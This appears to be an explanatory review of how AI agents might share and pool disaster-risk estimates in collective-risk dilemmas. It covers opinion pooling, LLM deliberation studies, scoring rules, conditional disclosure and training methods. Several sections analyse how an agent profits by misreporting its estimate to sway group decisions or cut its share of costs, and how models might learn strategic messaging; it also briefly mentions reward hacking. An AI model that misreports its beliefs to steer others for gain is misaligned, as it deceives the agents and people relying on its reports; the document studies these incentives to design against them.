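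The procedure works less well in collective-risk dilemmas than in Chicken. In Chicken, an agent that expects the other to hold firm does best to give way, even by its own private figures, so the agreed plan is self-enforcing. Suppose instead that agents with risk estimates of 0.3 and 0.8 play the two-agent game from the previous section. They average their estimates to 0.55 and agree to contribute 20 units each. The first agent still believes the risk is 0.3, so by its own estimate it does better to break the agreement. Averaging gives the agents a common model to act on but doesn't change what either believes, so something else has to hold them to the agreement.

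Clifton acknowledges other problems. Agents can agree on a model in which conflict is still rational, or on one that is wrong. For instance, two nuclear powers that both underestimate false alarms might put their weapons on a hair trigger in the belief that this was safe. Training agents to write down explicit models and goals for bargaining might also encourage them to pursue explicit goals single-mindedly in other settings, which could make them more dangerous.

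Developers also face a version of the original problem, because two agents can use the procedure only if their developers have trained them to combine reports and choose a solution in compatible ways. Clifton's formal analysis treats the developers as players whose common prior is the range of situations in which both train their agents. It also assumes that the agents will meet the same range after deployment, an assumption Clifton calls extremely unrealistic. Developers who can coordinate that closely could instead agree on a risk estimate and give it to all their agents. Those who can't have no assurance that their agents will be able to use the procedure together.

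## Exchanging risk estimates and the incentive to misreport them

Agents can still average their announced risk estimates even if they have different priors or can't work out what the others must have seen. Averaging is one form of opinion pooling, which is the use of any rule that combines several estimates into one. Pooling requires far less of the agents than the agreement theorems do, and simulations suggest that it can raise cooperation. But those simulations assume that the agents are honest, and an agent with savings at stake often has a reason to misreport its estimate.

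### Averaging by hand

The statistician Morris DeGroot described the simplest rule in 1974. In each round, every agent replaces its estimate with a weighted average of all the current estimates, including its own:

new estimate of agent *i* = sum over all agents *j* of (weight *i* gives to *j* × estimate of *j*)

Each agent replaces its estimate with a weighted average of everyone's estimates, using fixed weights that add up to 1. Suppose five agents put the risk at 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.9. If all the weights are equal, every agent moves to 0.42 in one round. If everyone gives the last agent twice as much weight as each of the others, they all move to 0.5. The consensus depends on how much weight each agent gets, which may have little to do with how accurate its estimate is.

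In 2002, Hegselmann and Krause proposed a rule under which each agent takes the plain average of all the estimates within a distance ε of its own. With ε = 0.25, the agent at 0.4 averages 0.2, 0.4 and 0.5, which gives 0.37, and ignores 0.1 and 0.9. All five agents update at the same time.

| Agent | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
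| 3 | 0.40 | 0.37 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.30 |
| 5 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

Four agents settle on 0.3, and the fifth never changes its estimate because no other agent is close enough to influence it. With ε = 0.5, all five would agree on 0.41 after two rounds.

### Cooperation when estimates converge

Chica Serrano and colleagues added the Hegselmann-Krause rule to a collective-risk dilemma. They simulated 1,000 agents in groups of five, where a group is safe if at least four members contribute. Half the agents start as contributors. A separate social network determines whose estimates an agent can see and whose behaviour it can copy. They tested 11 networks, including one built from a university's email traffic and one from citations between scientific papers. They ran each configuration 30 times, for up to 5,000 steps.

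After each round, an agent compares its payoff with that of a random neighbour and is more likely to copy the neighbour if the neighbour's payoff is higher. It calculates both payoffs with its own risk estimate. An agent that thinks disaster is unlikely therefore calculates only a small loss from being in a group that missed its target.

Cooperation generally rose with ε, as more of the population converged on a single estimate. When the average estimate was between about 0.38 and 0.48 and the estimates were widely spread, the share of contributors was more than 0.3 higher than in a population that started with the same estimates but never changed them. The average hardly changed. When ε was only 0.1, the estimates stayed in separate clusters and cooperation was about the same as without any exchange.

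The team also started some populations split into a worried camp and an unworried camp, with an average estimate of 0.5. In one population, 34% of agents contributed when estimates were fixed, and convergence added 45 percentage points. In the most polarised population, only 5% contributed at first, and convergence added at most 9 points. Both populations converged on an estimate of roughly 0.5, yet about 79% of agents contributed in the first and 14% in the second. This is probably because most contributors in the second population had already stopped contributing before the estimates converged, which left very few successful groups to copy.

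The copying rule helps explain why averaging works here. Suppose contributing costs a tenth of an agent's savings, and an agent that refused to contribute, and whose group failed, compares itself with a contributor whose group succeeded. With the team's settings, it copies the contributor with probability 50% if its risk estimate is 0.1, 88% if it is 0.5, and 98% if it is 0.9. Two agents with estimates of 0.1 and 0.9 therefore copy with an average probability of 74%, compared with 88% if both adopt their average estimate of 0.5. As in Merhej and colleagues' simulations, a low estimate discourages cooperation more than an equally extreme high one encourages it.

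Exchanging estimates did not cut the share of contributors by as much as 0.1 in any configuration, although averaging ended cooperation altogether in the earlier example with three payers. Every population started with an average estimate of about 0.2 or more, so the test did not include populations in which nearly all agents dismissed the danger.

The model has three limitations. First, it includes no true risk. The agents' payoffs depend on the risk they perceive, and no disaster ever happens, so the results measure cooperation and not whether it was worthwhile. A population that agreed on a risk of 0.41 would contribute just as much if the real risk were 0.02. Second, the agents see each other's actual estimates and cannot lie about them. Third, larger groups ended in full defection, according to a footnote in the paper. Part of the reason may be that early successes in large groups are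 too rare for contributing to spread. When half the agents contribute, a group of five has a 19% chance of including at least the four contributors it needs, but a group of twenty has only a 2% chance of including at least the fifteen it needs.

Making agents more attached to their own estimates had little effect on cooperation, even if the agents became more stubborn when their payoffs were high.

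Experiments with people show that communication helps, though the players mostly communicated something other than risk estimates. Tavoni, Dannenberg and colleagues (2011), in *Inequality, Communication and the Avoidance of Disastrous Climate Change*, had 240 students play the standard game in groups of six, with a 50% risk of losing everything. The computer chose everyone's contributions for the first three rounds. In some groups it made all players pay equally. In others it made half of them pay 4 units a round and the rest nothing, so those who paid nothing entered the fourth round richer. In half the groups of each kind, players could then make non-binding announcements, twice during the game, of how much they intended to contribute.

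| Starting position | Groups that succeeded without pledges | Groups that succeeded with pledges |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 5 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| Unequal | 2 of 10 | 6 of 10 |

Players mostly kept their word. With only ten groups in each condition, the evidence is only suggestive. Even the larger difference had an 8.5% probability of arising by chance in a one-sided test. The players also announced contributions rather than risk estimates, and they all knew that the risk was 50%. The pledges therefore helped them predict each other's contributions but did not align their views of the danger.

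*Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks* comes a little closer, because its players could tell each other how they felt about the game and how they expected it to go. This improved results by helping cooperative players persevere when their group fell behind, but it had no effect on committed free riders.

### Language models exchanging probabilities

When agents have separate evidence, averaging their estimates gives the wrong answer. In the previous section's example of two independent warnings, it would have left both agents at 0.45 instead of 0.88. A pooling rule can reach 0.88 by multiplying the starting odds of danger, 1 to 11, by 9 for each warning, which gives 81 to 11. The rule must take the starting odds as an input, because otherwise it would count them once for each agent.

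*What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (Chu and Shen, 2026) tested this kind of rule on language models. In one task, three agents each saw a different sensor reading that was right 70% of the time, and all three saw the same inspection result. The rule turned their reported probabilities into exactly the right joint probability in all 32 possible cases. In another task, one agent knew what a customer had ordered, a second knew what the product was, and the question was whether the two matched. Pooled probabilities gave the right answer in 44 of 60 cases, whereas a model given the underlying facts got all 60 right. The two Qwen models in the study had reported their own probabilities perfectly, so better forecasting would not have helped. As with the two dice in the previous section, the separate probabilities didn't show how the facts fitted together.

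Language models don't always average their estimates, either. Under DeGroot's rule and Hegselmann and Krause's, every estimate stays within the group's starting range. Pokharel and Dantu (2026), in *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation*, had groups of three agents diagnose diseases over five rounds of revision, with each agent seeing its own last answer and one neighbour's. The probability of the correct disease often rose above the highest starting figure in the group. The agents had all received the same symptoms, so they were not combining separate evidence.

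Pokharel and Dantu explain this by a hidden anchor, a belief that keeps pulling an agent's answers towards it whatever the other agents announce. They estimated the anchors from some conversations and used them to predict others. For Llama-3.1-70B, the anchors explained 44% of the variation in how answers changed from round to round, compared with about 5% for ordinary averaging. For gpt-oss-20b, averaging predicted better than the anchors, though not well. *Opinion dynamics and mutual influence with LLM agents through dialog simulation* (2026) found that averaging rules did describe language models' conversations about a neutral topic. A designer who wants agents to reach a shared risk estimate by discussion should therefore check where a given model's answers tend to settle, since the final estimate may fall outside the range of the opening ones.

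In the most practical experiment, Li, Tao and colleagues (2026, *Diverse Evidence, Better Forecasts*) gave three copies of GPT-5.4-mini up to 20 documents on each of 250 questions from a prediction market. They measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 for "yes", 0 for "no"), so lower is better. When all the copies read the same documents and debated, most of their disagreement disappeared after one round, and their errors became almost identical. The copies scored 0.182, slightly worse than the 0.178 they would have got by forecasting the overall share of "yes" outcomes for every question.

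The score fell to about 0.165 when the copies exchanged arguments and the documents behind them, but no probabilities. It fell to about the same level when each copy had some documents that the others did not, again without exchanging probabilities. On a second set of 231 questions, splitting up the documents helped significantly more than just hiding the probabilities. But when the documents were split and the copies exchanged only probabilities, their score was 0.169, which was not significantly worse. Exchanging probabilities seems to do the most harm when the agents have nothing new to tell each other, because each then treats the others' probabilities as confirmation.

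Larger populations don't necessarily avoid this. *Social Networks of LLM Agents* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) analyses agents that favour prominent senders and can attend to only some of the messages they receive. It proves for a simplified model that if attention is narrow enough, the group's estimate can be no more accurate than the average of eight independent estimates, however many agents take part.

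### Two reasons to lie

In all these exchanges, the agents had no reason to misreport their estimates, but in a collective-risk dilemma agents often have one. Whether they overstate or understate the risk depends on how the group uses the estimates.

Suppose six agents in the standard game agree to contribute 20 units each if the average of their announced estimates reaches 0.5, and nothing otherwise. Five of them announce 0.4. The sixth believes the risk is 0.6. If it announces 0.6, the average is 0.43, nobody contributes, and it expects to keep 16 units. If it announces 1.0, the average is 0.5, everyone contributes, and it keeps 20.

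By their own estimates, the other five lose from this, because each expected to keep 24 units if nobody paid. If they anticipate it, they can announce 0, and then the sixth agent can't change the outcome. If every agent reasons this way, they all announce either 0 or 1, and the average becomes a vote in which three out of six are enough. The group no longer learns how likely each agent thinks the disaster is, which was the point of asking for probabilities.

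Using the median instead of the average removes this temptation. With five estimates at 0.4, the median stays at 0.4 whatever the sixth agent announces. An agent whose estimate is above the median can change the median only by announcing something below it, which moves it further from the agent's own estimate. (In an even-sized group, the rule must pick one of the two middle estimates, not their average.) *Ordinal Hegselmann-Krause Systems* (2026) studies opinion exchange in which agents adopt the median of nearby opinions. It uses the median because averaging is often unrealistic, not to prevent misreporting. Under a median rule, however, an agent with strong evidence of great danger has no more influence than one that is only slightly worried.

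Repeated averaging is easier to manipulate than a single round. If the sixth agent keeps announcing 1.0 and the others follow DeGroot's rule with equal weights, they move from 0.4 to 0.5, then to 0.58, and approach 1. Under the Hegselmann-Krause rule with ε = 0.25, they would ignore an announcement of 1.0. But the sixth agent could announce a figure 0.25 above theirs each round, which would move them to 0.44, 0.48 and 0.53 in three rounds.

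Now suppose instead that all six agents believe the risk is 0.6 and that they divide the 120 units in proportion to the announced estimates, on the principle that those who see more danger should pay more. If all are honest, each pays 20. An agent that announces 0.3 pays

120 × 0.3 ÷ (0.3 + 5 × 0.6) ≈ 11 units,

and each of the others pays about 22. At a risk of 0.6 an agent is willing to pay up to 24, so the group still succeeds and the liar keeps 29 units instead of 20. If two agents lie in this way, the honest ones have to pay exactly 24. If three do, the honest ones would have to pay almost 27. They refuse, the group fails, and all six expect to keep 16.

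An agent may also lie by moving its estimate towards the expected consensus. *A Consensual Linear Opinion Pool* (2012) points out that experts may do this to protect their reputations. If a group uses the same announcements to decide whether to act and to divide the cost, an agent can have reasons to lie in opposite directions, and an observer can't correct for the bias without knowing which reason is stronger.

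### What a biased sender can convey

A receiver who knows that a sender is biased can still learn something from its messages. Crawford and Sobel showed how much in a 1982 model of "cheap talk", meaning messages that nobody can verify and that don't themselves change the sender's payoff. *Truthful AI Advisors* (Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues, 2026) sets out the standard version. A sender observes a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely, and sends a message. The receiver then chooses a number. The receiver wants its choice to match the true number, while the sender wants that choice to exceed the true number by a fixed amount *b*. Each loses the square of the distance between the receiver's choice and the number it wanted.

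If *b* is above zero, the sender cannot credibly report the exact number, because it would always add something to it. It can only convey which of several intervals the number is in, and each interval has to be 4*b* longer than the one below it. With *b* = 0.12, there can be at most two intervals, one below 0.26 and one above. The receiver responds to "low" with 0.13 and to "high" with 0.63, the midpoints. A sender that sees 0.26 would like the receiver to choose 0.38, halfway between the two responses, so it doesn't mind which message it sends. A sender that sees a lower number prefers to say "low", and one that sees a higher number prefers to say "high", so neither has a reason to lie.

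| Sender's bias *b* | Most intervals it can convey |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 |
| 0.04 | 4 |
| 0.08 | 3 |
| 0.12 | 2 |
| 0.25 or more | 1 (nothing) |

If the number is the risk of disaster and the sender benefits from other agents' caution, then with *b* = 0.12 it sends the same message whether the risk is 0.3 or 0.9. The listeners act as if the risk were 0.63. In the standard game, they could therefore split the target when the true risk is 0.3, which is too low to justify the effort. These intervals are the best case, because there is always another equilibrium in which the listeners ignore every message.

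*Communication Enhances LLMs' Stability in Strategic Thinking* (2026) reviews experiments in which people tended to reveal more than this theory predicts and listeners tended to trust them too much. Language models revealed even more when Hasani Balyani and colleagues gave eight of them the sender's role, told them the true number and the bias, and collected almost 40,000 messages. The models mostly announced the true number plus *b*. When *b* was 0.01, 99.5% of the announcements were within 0.002 of that sum. A receiver that knows *b* can subtract it and recover the truth, so the exaggeration gained the models nothing. Telling the models to maximise their own payoff, or to be honest, made almost no difference.

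This is only mildly encouraging for anyone who wants to pool language models' risk estimates, because the receiver has to know the bias. In the two examples above, the bias depends on what the agent believes and on how the group uses its answer. The models were also able to communicate more strategically. When the researchers told them how many intervals to use, the newer reasoning models named a correct interval in 20% to 99% of their messages, depending on the model and the bias. Models that developers train on payoffs from repeated dealings with the same listeners might learn to do this without being told the number of intervals.

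### Paying for accuracy

The usual way to make forecasters honest is to pay them according to how accurate they turn out to be. A scoring rule sets the payment as a function of the announced probability and what actually happened. It is strictly proper if a forecaster expects the highest payment only when it announces what it really believes. The quadratic rule pays a maximum amount, minus a penalty:

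payment = *K* × (1 − (outcome − announcement)²), where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if not.

An agent that believes *p* but announces *q* loses *K*(*q* − *p*)² on average, compared with announcing *p*. If it believes 0.6, it loses 0.16*K* by announcing 1.0 and 0.09*K* by announcing 0.3, so it would tell the truth if it cared only about the payment.

*Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (Boutilier, 2011) considers forecasters who also care about the decision that follows. In one example, a mayor will move a ceremony indoors if rain is likely, and the weather forecaster is related to the owner of the banquet hall. An ordinary scoring rule doesn't guarantee honesty in such cases. In the group that divides costs by announced risk, announcing 0.3 saves an agent about 9 units, so *K* would have to exceed 101 to make that lie unprofitable, while the whole target is only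 120. Even at 101, the agent would do best to announce about 0.45, because the penalty for a small lie is tiny compared with the saving.

Boutilier's solution is to add a payment that exactly cancels the forecaster's stake in the decision. For the sixth agent in the first example, this payment works as insurance. If the group does nothing, the agent pays 20 units when there is no disaster and receives 20 when there is, so it always ends up with 20, just as it does if the group acts. It then has no reason to push the decision either way, and even a small scoring payment makes honest reporting its best choice. But the designer has to know the agent's stake exactly. If the designer knows it only roughly, the method can limit how far the agent will misreport but can't rule out misreporting. A fully insured agent also has no reason of its own to prevent the disaster, so the method is better suited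 to agents that only forecast than to agents that must also decide whether to contribute.

Prediction markets extend the idea to many forecasters. In the version Boutilier describes, anyone can replace the current forecast by paying what the previous forecaster is owed and collecting the payment for the new forecast. A forecaster who thinks the current forecast is wrong therefore expects to profit by correcting it. Traders with a stake in the decision still need compensation, and Boutilier notes that each may need more than a single forecaster would.

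All these payments require observing the outcome, and that requirement is the hardest to meet in a collective-risk dilemma. The agents estimate the probability of disaster *if the group misses its target*. A group that reaches the target never learns whether disaster would have followed a miss, so nobody can score its members' forecasts. To pay for accuracy, a designer would have to either let some groups miss the target or find similar cases whose outcomes are already known.

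A related problem arises when a forecast affects whether the event happens. A warning may lead a group to prevent the disaster it predicts, which makes the forecaster look like an alarmist. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (2022) shows that strictly proper scoring rules can reward dishonesty when forecasters can change the probability they are forecasting. The paper identifies some rules that still work, but it assumes that forecasters who lie face a penalty from audits, and it says it is unclear how to impose such a penalty on algorithms. Asking only for the probability of disaster if the target is missed reduces this problem but brings back the previous one.

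Honest and dishonest forecasts of rare events are hard to tell apart. Under the quadratic rule, an agent that believes the risk is 1% expects to lose only one ten-thousandth of *K* by announcing zero. A logarithmic rule, which pays according to the logarithm of the probability given to what happened, imposes an unlimited penalty for that lie if the disaster occurs, but someone has to be able to collect it. It also takes many cases to see who was right. After 100 missed targets, the chance of having had no disasters is 37% if the risk is 1% each time and 13% if it is 2%.

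If the disaster would end the game, payment for accuracy can fail completely. An agent that could never collect or spend a payment after a disaster cares only about what it receives if no disaster happens. Under the quadratic rule, that payment is *K*(1 − *q*²), which is highest when the agent announces a risk of zero, whatever it believes. A market has the same flaw, because a contract that pays out in a disaster is worthless if nobody will be left to honour it.

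One way around this is to pay the pessimist up front. Suppose an agent receives 40 units now and must repay 100 if a set date passes without disaster. It breaks even if it puts the risk at 0.6, so the terms it accepts reveal something about its estimate. The agent must have a use for the money before the date, and there must be a way to make it repay if no disaster occurs. The standard game meets neither condition, because only savings at the end count.

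### Showing the evidence

An agent can also support its estimate with evidence that the others can check without waiting to see whether the disaster happens. Suppose an agent has evidence that justifies a risk estimate of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 or 0.8, each equally likely, and wants the others to believe the risk is high. It can show them the evidence or keep quiet, but it can't fake it. If the others took silence to mean the average estimate, 0.5, an agent with evidence for 0.6 or 0.8 would do better to show it. Silence would then suggest 0.2 or 0.4, an average of 0.3, so an agent with evidence for 0.4 would show it too. Only an agent with evidence for 0.2 would have nothing to gain by showing it, so the others can infer from silence that the estimate is 0.2.

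Economists call this unraveling, and it explains why the fully informed panel in Vosooghi and Caparrós's model ends up revealing everything. DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023), in *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, list cases in which unraveling fails. Showing evidence may take substantial resources, or listeners may be unsure whether the agent has any evidence. The evidence may also reveal other information that the agent has good reason to hide. In their example, two countries could avoid a war if one let inspectors verify its army's strength, but it refuses because the inspectors would also discover a weak point and expose it to a surprise attack, so the war happens. An AI agent could be in the same position if others could use the logs it needs to prove a danger to exploit its system.

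To remedy this, DiGiovanni and Clifton make disclosure conditional. Each agent submits a program that can examine the other agents' programs and that reveals its agent's private information only to programs that will reveal theirs and carry out an agreed plan. If one agent's program won't, the others share information among themselves, withhold it from that agent, and choose the actions that leave it worst off. DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that this can support any feasible outcome that gives each agent at least as much as it would get if the others were punishing it. This includes all the efficient outcomes, some of which cannot be achieved when agents can only make unverifiable claims.

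The programs could easily get stuck, each waiting to see what the others do. To prevent this, each program simulates the others but has a small chance, at every step, of cooperating without checking. A shared random signal makes all the programs do this at the same moment, so the chain of simulations always ends. Cooperating without checking also leaves them slightly open to exploitation.

In the collective-risk dilemma, the harshest punishment is for the others to contribute nothing. At a risk of 0.6, this would leave the agent that understated its estimate with an expected 16 units instead of 29. The punishers would also lose units, but their programs would already have committed them to the punishment. The threat also has to work before any disaster, because nobody can punish an agent afterwards.

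The method requires agents that can read each other's code, confirm that this code controls what the others do, and make binding commitments in advance. DiGiovanni and Clifton state that neither human institutions nor current AI systems are transparent enough or able to make such commitments. Agents from different developers might not understand each other's commitments, and they may not share the common prior that the proofs assume.

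Disclosure doesn't depend on the disaster happening, so it suits rare or final catastrophes better than payment for accuracy does. But for a disaster that has never happened, the available evidence is indirect, such as near misses and test results, and agents with different priors may interpret it in opposite ways. Agents whose estimates differ only because of their training have no evidence to show and could at most prove that their estimates are sincere. Such proof would expose an agent that announces 0.3 while believing 0.6, but it wouldn't bring two honest agents' estimates any closer together.

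## Building a shared estimate into trained agents

If training drove the agents' estimates apart, a designer could try to use training to bring them together. Most learning systems have no setting for the estimate, so even someone who controls all the agents usually can't skip the discussion and set every estimate to, say, 0.6.

### Where the estimate lies

A model-free learner finds out how well each action pays without learning why. The agents simulated by Merhej and colleagues are of this kind. The average loss that such an agent suffers when it refuses to contribute is

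chance that the group misses its target × chance that disaster follows × size of the loss.

In the game, an agent that loses 0.36 per game by refusing to contribute may be in groups that always miss the target, with a 0.3 risk of catastrophe when they do, or in groups that miss it a third of the time, with a risk of 0.9. The agent records only the product of the risk and the miss rate, so it has no separate risk estimate for a designer to overwrite. The designer could replace the agent's scores with those that training at a risk of 0.6 would have produced, but those scores also depend on how often the other agents contribute.

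A model-based learner builds a model of how the world responds to its actions and uses it to plan. The risk of disaster after a missed target can be a parameter of that model, which a designer can set directly to 0.6. If the agent keeps learning, the designer must also decide how much new evidence changes the estimate. One common method treats the starting estimate as a record of past observations. If 0.6 stands for 6 disasters in 10 missed targets, then 20 real missed targets without a disaster lower the estimate to 6/30, or 0.2. If it stands for 600 disasters in 1,000, the same experience lowers it only to 0.59. The heavier weighting keeps the agents' estimates closer together, but it also makes a wrong estimate harder to correct.

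A language model's estimate may be written in its prompt, where whoever writes the prompt can easily change it. It may also be a disposition that training has spread across the model's weights, where nobody can look it up or edit it directly. A model can have both, and they may conflict.

### Rare disasters

When disasters are rare, luck gives identical agents different estimates, and a group of six is very likely to include some agents that have seen a disaster and some that haven't. Suppose disaster follows 1% of missed targets, and each agent's experience is independent of the others'. After 100 missed targets each, all six agents have seen a disaster in only about 6% of groups.

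| Missed targets per agent | Agents that have seen no disaster | Groups of six in which all have seen one | Groups in which only some have |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 37% | 6% | 93% |
| 200 | 13% | 42% | 58% |
| 300 | 5% | 74% | 26% |
| 500 | 1% | 96% | 4% |

Even agents that have all seen a disaster may disagree about how common disasters are. Each agent would need about 10,000 missed targets before the frequency it had observed was typically within 10% of the true frequency. An agent never reaches that accuracy if its record of disasters fades by a thousandth with every game, as in Merhej's simulations. The record keeps fluctuating by about 22% of its average however long training lasts, even if every game ends in a missed target.

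If agents always played together and suffered every disaster together, their estimates would not diverge in this way. But after 100 missed targets, there would be a 37% chance that they all agreed there was no danger.

People's reactions to rare events can widen such differences. According to *LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns* (2025), people who learn about a rare event from experience tend to act as if it were less likely than it is. The effect can reverse after a recent bad experience. *Quantifying Harm* (2022) gives the example of Americans who drove instead of flying after the attacks of September 11, 2001, which led to more deaths overall. Two people with the same long-run record may therefore act differently because one recently experienced a disaster. In experiments, however, people's sensitivity to a rare event falls for a few rounds after it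 happens, then climbs to a peak 12 to 15 rounds later.

Rare events also cause problems for agents that estimate each other's beliefs by sampling. Nayebi proves that if two agents' priors differ by a distance ν, some methods may need on the order of 1/ν samples before the agents can exchange a single message. If the agents disagree only about a one-in-a-million event, that means about a million samples. Nayebi recommends that testers concentrate on the situations that matter most for safety instead of covering everything evenly. This is good advice, and the table above supports it. But Nayebi also concludes that reward hacking, in which agents exploit flaws in how their designers measure success, is "globally inevitable", which a worst-case example can't establish.

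### How success hides the danger

Agents that keep reaching their target get no new evidence of the danger, and they may also forget the old evidence. *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues, 2016) describes this forgetting in single agents that use deep Q-networks, neural networks that estimate the long-run reward of each action. Once such an agent learns to avoid a catastrophe, it stops collecting examples of it. Newer experience replaces the old examples in the training data, the network's estimates drift, and the agent returns to the danger. Even in a toy problem with two actions, the agent repeated this cycle for as long as it kept learning. A bigger penalty doesn't help, because it has no effect on training once it has dropped out of the data.

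The paper's remedy is a second network, the "fear model", which predicts the probability that a catastrophe will follow within a few steps. It trains on a permanent store of dangerous situations. The main network then learns from rewards reduced by this probability times a constant, λ. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the best policy enters dangerous situations with probability at most ε, the reduction lowers average reward by at most λε. The method let agents avoid catastrophe indefinitely in toy problems and improved results in several Atari games.

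A fear model gives a model-free agent something like an explicit risk estimate, but the estimate is not the true probability, because half of the model's training examples come from the dangerous store and half from a safe one, however rare catastrophes are. Suppose agents used fear models in a one-round collective-risk game with a risk of 0.3. The dangerous store would contain missed targets that ended in disaster, and the safe store would contain everything else, including missed targets that did not end in disaster. Agents whose groups miss half their targets would learn to predict disaster after a miss with probability 0.71, while agents whose groups miss a tenth would learn 0.93. This may not matter to a designer who only wants agents to avoid danger, but a designer who wants a shared estimate would have to correct each agent's figure for how often its groups miss their targets.

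### When the other agents are learning too

An agent's losses also change when the other agents change their behavior. If the others start to contribute more and the share of missed targets falls from 60% to 20%, the average loss from refusing falls by two thirds. A model-free agent can't distinguish this from a two-thirds fall in the risk itself.

*The Price of Paranoia* (Ganguly, Jonnalagadda and colleagues, 2026) studies how this kind of instability destroys cooperation. It uses a stag hunt, a game in which two players do best if both cooperate but a lone cooperator does badly. In the main example, mutual cooperation gives each player 5, cooperating alone gives −5, and defecting gives 2 whatever the partner does. Cooperating is therefore worthwhile if the partner cooperates at least 70% of the time. A partner that is still learning will sometimes defect while exploring, and an agent that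 reacts too strongly to these defections may stop cooperating for good. The "risk" in this paper is the partner's unpredictability, and there is no disaster whose probability the agents could agree on.

One natural precaution is to make agents risk-averse, for example by valuing each action at its average reward minus β times the standard deviation, which measures how much the reward varies. Ganguly and colleagues show that this backfires in the stag hunt, because cooperating is a gamble and playing safe is not. With β = 0.4, the partner must cooperate 84% of the time instead of 70%. (The paper's own formula gives only 72%, but it appears to divide by the gap between the payoffs once too often.)

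The same precaution can have the opposite effect in a collective-risk dilemma, where refusing to pay is also risky. In the earlier game, two agents must each pay 20 of their 40 units to avert a 0.8 risk of disaster. A risk-neutral agent pays if it is at least 25% confident that the other will, while an agent with β = 0.4 needs only about 7% confidence. So the paper's warning about risk aversion doesn't necessarily apply to agents that face a disaster.

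Ganguly and colleagues propose leaving the rewards unchanged and reducing how much the agent learns from each attempt at cooperation when its partner has been unpredictable. They argue that this lowers the 70% threshold. At their setting β = 1, their formula gives 68%, but their list of predictions gives 58%. By the paper's own condition, however, the threshold falls only while the agent's average past reward is higher than the reward for playing safe. Once that average reflects current results, the threshold returns to 70%. The method seems useful for making an agent more patient with a partner that used to be reliable, but it doesn't lower the threshold permanently.

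In their tests, agents that used the method cooperated more than 92% of the time with a noisy partner, compared with about 75% for a standard algorithm. But the partner acted at random and did not learn, so the tests left out the mutual learning that the paper is about. So much cooperation also may not have been wise. With the payoffs above, cooperating with a partner that cooperates half the time earns 0 on average, while playing safe earns 2.

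### Paying to find out

Agents could investigate the risk instead of inferring it from their losses. In the model by Zhou and colleagues, informed agents pay a fee to do this, and the risk in each game is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 1. The 60 agents play in groups of six, and a group is protected if at least three members each contribute a tenth of their endowment.

The simulated population began with equal numbers of informed agents, agents that always contribute and agents that never do. If no type had an advantage, each would have had a one-in-three chance of taking over. The informed agents' chance was higher than that only when the fee was low and their risk threshold for contributing was moderate. For most combinations of fee and threshold, it was lower.

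A short calculation helps to explain why. Suppose an agent is pivotal in a fixed share of its games, whatever the risk. Knowing the risk lets it contribute only when that is worthwhile. This earns it at most 2.5% of its endowment per game more than the better of always contributing and never contributing. The gain is largest when the agent is pivotal in a fifth of its games. If the other five members each contribute half the time, the gain is 1.6%. This advantage is small because the agent counts only its own savings, although its contribution may save the whole group.

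The informed agents were most likely to spread when they required a risk of about 0.5 before cooperating, but they raised cooperation most when they required a low risk. When they required more than 0.5, a higher fee for information increased cooperation because fewer agents were informed and refused to cooperate. Zhou and colleagues assume that agents who pay learn the exact risk, though they acknowledge that real assessments contain errors. If each agent made its own error, the agents would not share an estimate even if they had all paid.

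One agent could investigate for all the others and split the cost with them. Each agent would then pay little for the information, but the others would depend on an agent that might have reasons to misreport what it found.

### Giving agents the same experience

If agents pool their records, they can all learn from the same disasters. Six agents with 100 missed targets each would have 600 between them, and the chance of a record with no disasters would fall from 37% to 0.2%. The group would typically have seen between four and eight disasters, so its estimate might still be far from the true 1%, but every member would share it.

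Pooling has drawbacks besides the communication it requires. It adds nothing if the agents were always in the same group and suffered every disaster together, because their six records are then identical. It also hides real differences in the agents' exposure to disaster. In the most divided population that Merhej and colleagues simulated, a combined record would have shown disaster after half of all missed targets. That rate would have been correct if the agents had merely learned the wrong risk, but it would have misled all of them if half had really been in no danger and the other half had been certain to suffer.

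Centralized training goes further by using a single network, called a centralized critic, that receives all the agents' observations and actions and evaluates each agent's actions during training. Afterwards the agents act separately. Because the critic's input includes every agent's contributions, it can in principle distinguish a fall in the danger from a fall in the number of missed targets. However, one developer has to control all the agents, and any error in the critic will affect all of them. In their workshop paper, Merhej and colleagues observe that methods for promoting cooperation among learning agents had focused on two-player games, and that most were for tasks in which the players' interests coincide. They chose independent learners partly because the alternatives required so much information sharing.

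Designers can also make disasters more common in simulation than they really are. *FIRE* (2022) does this when training an agent to move computing work between servers that occasionally fail, then corrects for the extra failures with importance weights. If the true risk is 1% and the simulator produces disasters half the time, each disaster counts for 0.01 ÷ 0.5 = 0.02 of a normal experience, and each escape counts for 0.99 ÷ 0.5 = 1.98. On average the agent learns the same values as it would in the real world, but it experiences dozens of disasters in 100 games instead of perhaps none.

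To calculate these weights, the designer must already know the true risk. *Zipfian environments for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) argues that a general solution for learning from very uneven experience shouldn't depend on knowing how that experience is uneven, which may be hard to work out in practice. But every agent trained with the same weights learns from the same assumed risk, which helps a designer who wants agreement, although the agents all learn the same mistake if the assumption is wrong. For example, to give every agent an estimate of 0.6, the designer would train them all in a simulator where 60% of missed targets end in disaster.

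### Changing the rewards

A designer who knows the risk can train agents without simulating disasters. In Merhej's game, an agent that refused to contribute loses 1.204 points in a disaster, so at a risk of 1% its expected loss from a missed target is 0.012 points. If training replaces disasters with a penalty of 0.012 points for every missed target, the average loss from refusing stays the same, but the agent can learn from every missed target instead of waiting for a rare disaster. Adding rewards or penalties to guide learning is called reward shaping. It comes closest to setting a model-free learner's estimate directly, but the agent still doesn't represent a probability, and it will keep responding to the penalty if the real danger disappears.

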